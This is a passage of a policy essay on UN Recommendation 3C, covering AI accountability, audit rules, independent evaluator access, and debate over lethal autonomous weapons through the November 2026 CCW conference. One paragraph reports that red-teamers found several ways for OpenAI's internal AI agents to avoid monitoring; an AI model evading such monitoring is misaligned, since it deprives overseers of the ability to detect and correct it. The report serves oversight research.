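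The 2019 documents use the term accountability differently. The OECD used "accountable" to mean that people answer for a system's proper functioning. The EU experts included audits and redress under accountability. In IEEE's guide, the accountability principle is that a system should provide "an unambiguous rationale" for its decisions, which most readers would call explanation. A bank could claim to meet IEEE's headline principle on accountability by publishing its formula, while accepting no liability and leaving the loan applicant with nobody to sue. Jobin and colleagues found similar differences over transparency. Some documents recommend disclosing source code, and others recommend disclosing a system's limitations or how it uses data.

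One reply is that vague rules can still settle particular cases if someone has the authority to interpret them. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights does not mention algorithms, yet a Dutch court used it to strike down the legislation behind the SyRI fraud detection system. Vague texts can also become more precise later. In 2023 the OECD revised the definition of "AI system" in its 2019 recommendation, and EU legislators then used very similar wording in the AI Act, which is binding.

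The reply works better for the OECD principles than for 3C. In both examples a court or a legislature did the interpreting. The panel ended 3C by asking many parties to "think through" how standards apply in different social settings, conceding that this difficult work remained. It did not say who should decide if those parties disagreed.

### The UN advisory body

In the Roadmap, Guterres proposed an advisory body that could discuss standards, but he did not propose any standards, auditors or certificates.

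The body that the UN formed in 2023 had 39 members and finished its work in September 2024 with *Governing AI for Humanity*. Its closest recommendation to 3C was an "AI standards exchange", where standards organisations, companies and others would keep a register of existing standards and identify missing ones. This would give an auditor looking for criteria for a loan model, at most, a better list of standards written by others. The body also proposed an international scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue among governments. The General Assembly established both in August 2025, but neither has the job of inspecting AI systems.

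### Audit law and practice in 2026

Binding rules on inspection came instead from the EU's AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, the Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Next Web described these powers in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). The powers let the Commission inspect a model but do not require every developer to hire an auditor.

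The Illinois law SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large developers of the most advanced models, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028, nine years after the panel called for audits.

Both sets of rules are aimed at companies that build powerful general models, not at a bank that refuses loans. The AI Act deals with the bank separately by listing software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but it generally lets developers of such software check their own compliance. The simple loan formula above might not face even that requirement, because the Act is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules people wrote by hand.

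Some developers have voluntarily given access to outside evaluators. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced in October that six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

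This kind of access can reveal problems. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, 2026) describes a three-week test by two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research. They found several ways for OpenAI's internal AI agents to avoid monitoring. They also found that when the test began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, which train models by trial and reward. OpenAI says in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) that it now monitors all such runs for its most capable models.

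The arrangements still fall short of what 3C describes. The companies chose to admit the assessors and had a say in what they may examine, so a developer with more to hide could decline to invite any. The assessors also have no agreed "engineering and ethical standards" to test against, so they can report what they find but cannot certify that a system has passed. It is hard to credit the panel with either the rules or the arrangements, since legislatures made the EU and Illinois rules and the companies made their own arrangements years after 3C.

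## Keeping life-and-death decisions with humans

In Recommendation 3C, the panel wrote that "life and death decisions should not be delegated to machines." It did not specify a field, such as war, medicine or transport, or explain what counts as a decision or as delegating one.

The panel wrote its sentence on life-and-death decisions with autonomous weapons in mind. Its discussion of these weapons leads up to the sentence and backs Guterres's call to ban them. In March 2019 he had called machines that can kill without human involvement "politically unacceptable, morally repugnant", and in paragraph 55 of the Roadmap he linked the panel's sentence to that ban. The UN has therefore mostly read the sentence as being about lethal autonomous weapons systems, which select and attack human targets without a person choosing each one, though states dispute the exact definition. The wording is much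 broader, and a hospital that took it literally would have to switch off equipment that keeps patients alive.

### What counts as delegating a decision

A life-and-death decision can mean a choice that affects whether somebody lives. People delegate that decision when a machine, instead of a person, makes the choice in a particular case. They may still have set rules for the machine beforehand, and the tighter those rules are, the less they have delegated.

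The panel plainly meant to rule out attacks in which a commander chooses the place and time but software selects who is killed. An example would be an army sending a drone over a town for two hours to attack anyone its software classifies as an enemy fighter.

A warship's automatic missile defence is harder to classify. A missile flying at 300 metres per second arrives 20 seconds after it appears on radar 6 kilometres away, so the crew may let the system fire by itself, delegating a decision on which their lives depend. But the system is meant to hit objects, and an officer switches on the automatic mode for a known danger and can switch it off. It endangers people when it mistakes an aircraft for a missile.

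An implanted defibrillator shocks the heart when it detects a dangerous rhythm. It can't wait for a doctor, because the patient may be unconscious within seconds. A literal reading of Recommendation 3C would forbid the device, and hardly anyone would accept that. The patient agreed to the implant, a doctor set its thresholds, and it never weighs one person's life against another's.

Pedestrians have not agreed to the risk a driverless car poses, and they may live or die depending on whether it brakes. But the car is not designed to target people, and in nearly every situation the same manoeuvre is best for everyone.

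Hospital triage is probably closer to the drone than to the car. If two patients need the last intensive care bed and the hospital admits whichever one the software ranks higher, the software has chosen between them. The ranking also depends on a disputed value judgement, such as whether to favour the patient with more years left to live. If a doctor reads the ranking and makes the decision, rather than just approving the software's choice, the hospital has delegated only the advice.

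A narrower rule, that no machine should choose which person to kill or which person to save instead of another, would fit these cases better. It would forbid the drone and the automatic triage, but allow the defibrillator, the missile defence and, nearly always, the car. The panel's sentence does not make these distinctions.

### Evidence that machines can do better

Waymo analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). A rule that kept people at the wheel on principle would therefore lead to many injuries.

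The figure covers injuries, most of which are not fatal, and dilemmas in which a car must choose between people are too rare to affect it. It is also an average, and a car that crashes much less often than people do can still make mistakes that few people would make. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

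The medical evidence comes from simulated cases in which Microsoft's system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians asked questions and ordered tests. Microsoft AI reported in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) that the system was right on 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%.

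That is a strong reason to consult the system. But who should get the last bed, unlike a diagnosis, is not a question of fact. The results are also a problem for anyone who wants a doctor to have the final word. If a doctor who would be right 36% of the time overrules a system that is right 83% of the time, the patient will usually be worse off, unless the doctor is good at spotting the system's errors.

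Neither result transfers easily to war, where the enemy has strong reasons to fool the machine. But both show that an argument against all delegation cannot rest on machines being error-prone. The main arguments about weapons mostly have a different basis.

### Dignity

Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council that it may be inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill. He reasoned that killing is compatible with the victim's dignity only if somebody who understands what a death means has considered whether to cause it. A machine does not understand this and only matches sensor data to a description of a target. On this reasoning, a machine wrongs the person it kills even where a soldier could lawfully have fired the same shot.

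Peter Asaro made a related argument from legal procedure in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012). A court does not let an automatic process condemn a defendant, because justice requires a person to consider the particular case. Asaro held that a decision to kill also requires a person to consider the case.

The best objection is that human soldiers often fall short of the same standard. A gunner who shells a trench 20 kilometres away has never seen the people in it and does not consider them one by one. If the gunner's shells would kill ten bystanders and an autonomous weapon would kill two, it is hard to argue that using the shells would show more respect for the dignity of the eight additional people killed.

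Defenders can reply that the gunner decided to attack that trench at that moment and could have held fire. This is reasonable, but it lowers the standard by requiring a person to decide on each attack rather than consider each victim. The drone over the town still fails this lower standard, but a weapon that an officer launches at a particular trench might pass, even if software guides it there.

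Heyns himself asked for a moratorium rather than an immediate ban, and conceded that robots would not kill out of revenge or panic.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow, in *Killer Robots* (2007), imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly surrendered. If a human pilot did this, a court could try the pilot for a war crime. Sparrow argued that nobody could fairly take the pilot's place:

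1. People can fight a war justly only if somebody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it.
2. The programmers cannot predict what a weapon will do once it has learned from experience, and the commander does not control which targets it picks.
3. It is unfair to hold people responsible for what they could neither predict nor control.
4. Nobody can meaningfully punish a machine.

If all four are true, using such a weapon is wrong.

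Critics object that a commander who knowingly launches an unpredictable weapon is responsible for launching it, much as someone who lets a dangerous dog loose is responsible for its bites. A state could also agree to pay for any harm its weapons cause. Sparrow anticipated the point about commanders and replied that the more a weapon chooses for itself, the less fair it is to blame the person who sent it. Criminal law partly supports him, because war crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so a commander who was merely careless might be acquitted. If the state paid compensation, that still wouldn't lead to anyone's conviction.

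The gap is therefore more serious for guilt than for compensation, because legislators can decide in advance who must pay, as they can for a bank's loan software. The argument also weakens as weapons become more predictable, since its premise about programmers and commanders is a factual claim that engineers could make false.

### The judgement that the laws of war require

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, forbids attacks on civilians and on anyone who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. It also forbids attacks that can be expected to cause excessive civilian harm in relation to the military advantage. Opponents of autonomous weapons argue that applying these rules takes judgement about context, that machines lack this judgement, and that an army that leaves the choice to a machine will therefore break the law. For example, destroying a radar might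 justify a risk to two civilians on the morning of an offensive, but the same risk could be excessive a week later, when the radar no longer protects anything.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin came to the opposite conclusion in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). He argued that a robot does not get angry or frightened and does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until the target is certain. He proposed an "ethical governor", software that blocks any attack that would break the rules programmed into it. He compared robots with real soldiers rather than ideal ones, and cited a US Army survey in which about 10% of the troops questioned in Iraq reported mistreating non-combatants.

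One reply is that a governor can apply rules only to the information it receives. If the weapon mistakes a shovel for a rifle, the governor will approve the attack. This reply was stronger in 2010 than it is now, and it would be rash to assume that machines will keep making such mistakes more often than soldiers do.

A more durable reply is that the law puts these duties on people. Commanders have to judge whether an attack is lawful, and they can't do so without knowing whom the weapon will attack, where and when. Arkin could answer that commanders already rely on test records for guided missiles. That would be a fair point, so this reply supports strict limits on where and how long a weapon operates better than it supports a ban on every weapon that chooses a target.

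### When a person only approves

A person required to approve each attack may have no real opportunity to disagree, even though the requirement seems to satisfy 3C. In March 2003, a US Patriot battery near the Iraqi border shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The system had misclassified the jet as an incoming missile. The operators made the final decision to fire, but they had about a minute to make it and relied on the system's classification.

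Yuval Abraham reported in *'Lavender'* (2024), for the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine, that Israeli officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person whom a system called Lavender had marked as a suspected militant in Gaza. His sources said the officers knew that about one in ten of these markings was wrong. The Israeli military replied that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence and that analysts examined targets independently.

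Approving a machine's recommendation counts as a decision only if the person has time, some information from another source, and the authority to refuse. If an officer is approving a machine's list of names, one way to check is to add known errors to the list and count how many the officer rejects. A warship's crew may have more control than that officer, even though the ship's gun fires by itself, because the crew chose a narrow task for it.

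### The law before the treaty talks

No treaty specifically bans lethal autonomous weapons, but existing law already restricts them. In General Comment 36 on the right to life, adopted in October 2018, the Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, wrote that weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgement" raise difficult questions, including who is legally responsible. It said states should not develop or use them unless it has been established that their use conforms with the right to life and other international law. The comment is authoritative guidance but is not itself binding. A state that could show that its weapon complied would meet the committee's test and still violate the panel's recommendation that life-and-death decisions stay with humans.

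States mainly discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties and separate protocols for particular kinds of weapon. These talks began in 2014, so the panel joined an existing debate. In November 2019 the states endorsed 11 guiding principles. The principles do not ban any weapon, but under them humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, and humans must remain responsible for decisions to use them because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines".

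The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps to develop humanitarian law, proposed more definite rules in May 2021. It wanted states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict, and those designed or used to attack people. For other autonomous weapons, it recommended human supervision and limits on targets, duration, area and scale. These rules would ban the drone over the town but could still allow a ship's missile defence.

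### Who wants a treaty

The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, by 152 votes to 4 with 11 abstentions. The resolution asked Secretary-General Guterres to collect states' views. A second resolution passed a year later, by 166 votes to 3 with 15 abstentions, and led to consultations in New York. The United States voted for both resolutions but against a third in 2025.

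On 29 October 2026 the Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW's parties to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against and China abstained, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞.

In a paper of 4 November, the US government argued that states could revise a non-binding document as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Russia has long maintained that existing law is enough. China has supported a ban in principle but defined the forbidden weapons narrowly. One of its criteria is that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started.

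On the other side, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama asked for a new protocol within a year. By the middle of the November conference, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, from the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots. In a video message to the conference, Guterres urged states to move towards negotiating one with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", as Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots'* (2026) reports.

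The delegates could work from a set of "elements" for a future instrument, which the CCW's expert group had agreed on in September 2026 and over 70 states had backed as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The elements describe a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and attack a target without an operator intervening, unless the person planning or carrying out the attack chose the specific target and the timing. Under the elements, states should use such weapons within a responsible human chain of command, limit their targets, duration and area, be able to stop them where feasible, and guard against operators trusting the machine too much.

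These conditions would make the drone over the town harder to use lawfully, but they would not stop software from choosing a human target. According to 日本時事新聞, the ICRC pointed out that the experts had failed to agree on prohibitions. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch judged the text a sufficient foundation for negotiations, although it did not reflect all the group's progress.

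### The outcome of the November 2026 conference

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, instructed the expert group on lethal autonomous weapons to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" specifying how humanitarian law applies to these weapons and how states should implement it. The conference did not ban the weapons or agree to negotiate a binding treaty, and it left the instrument's legal status open. The group must report to the CCW's parties in 2028 and recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether to adopt it as a binding protocol.

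| Proposal or decision | What the group would produce | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria and six other states | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Proposal in the conference papers | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| Adopted decision | An instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

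All CCW decisions need consensus, so a single state can block any of them. Magnus Løvold, who favours a treaty, describes the drafting in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). At about 2 a.m. on the last night, the text still included "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and they were gone by 3.30 a.m.

The conference's president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, nevertheless told AFP that he expected the process to establish "which weapons can be forbidden" under humanitarian law and which ones states can regulate (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). He called the deal a significant achievement. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Farge that it was "disappointing but could have been much worse" (*States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*,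 2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

The diplomat's verdict seems about right. The expert group previously had to list elements of an instrument, and it must now write the instrument itself. But any state can block a binding protocol again in 2028.

Supporters could negotiate outside the CCW, as governments did for the treaties banning anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They would no longer need Russian or American consent, but both countries would probably stay out. Within the CCW, a 1995 protocol banned blinding lasers before armies used them, and it had 111 parties by May 2026.

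On 3 December 2026, the ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* argued again for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Its title is close to the panel's wording, but the proposed ban is much narrower than the panel's recommendation and would not affect defibrillators, cars or hospital software. The expert group next meets on 1 March 2027.
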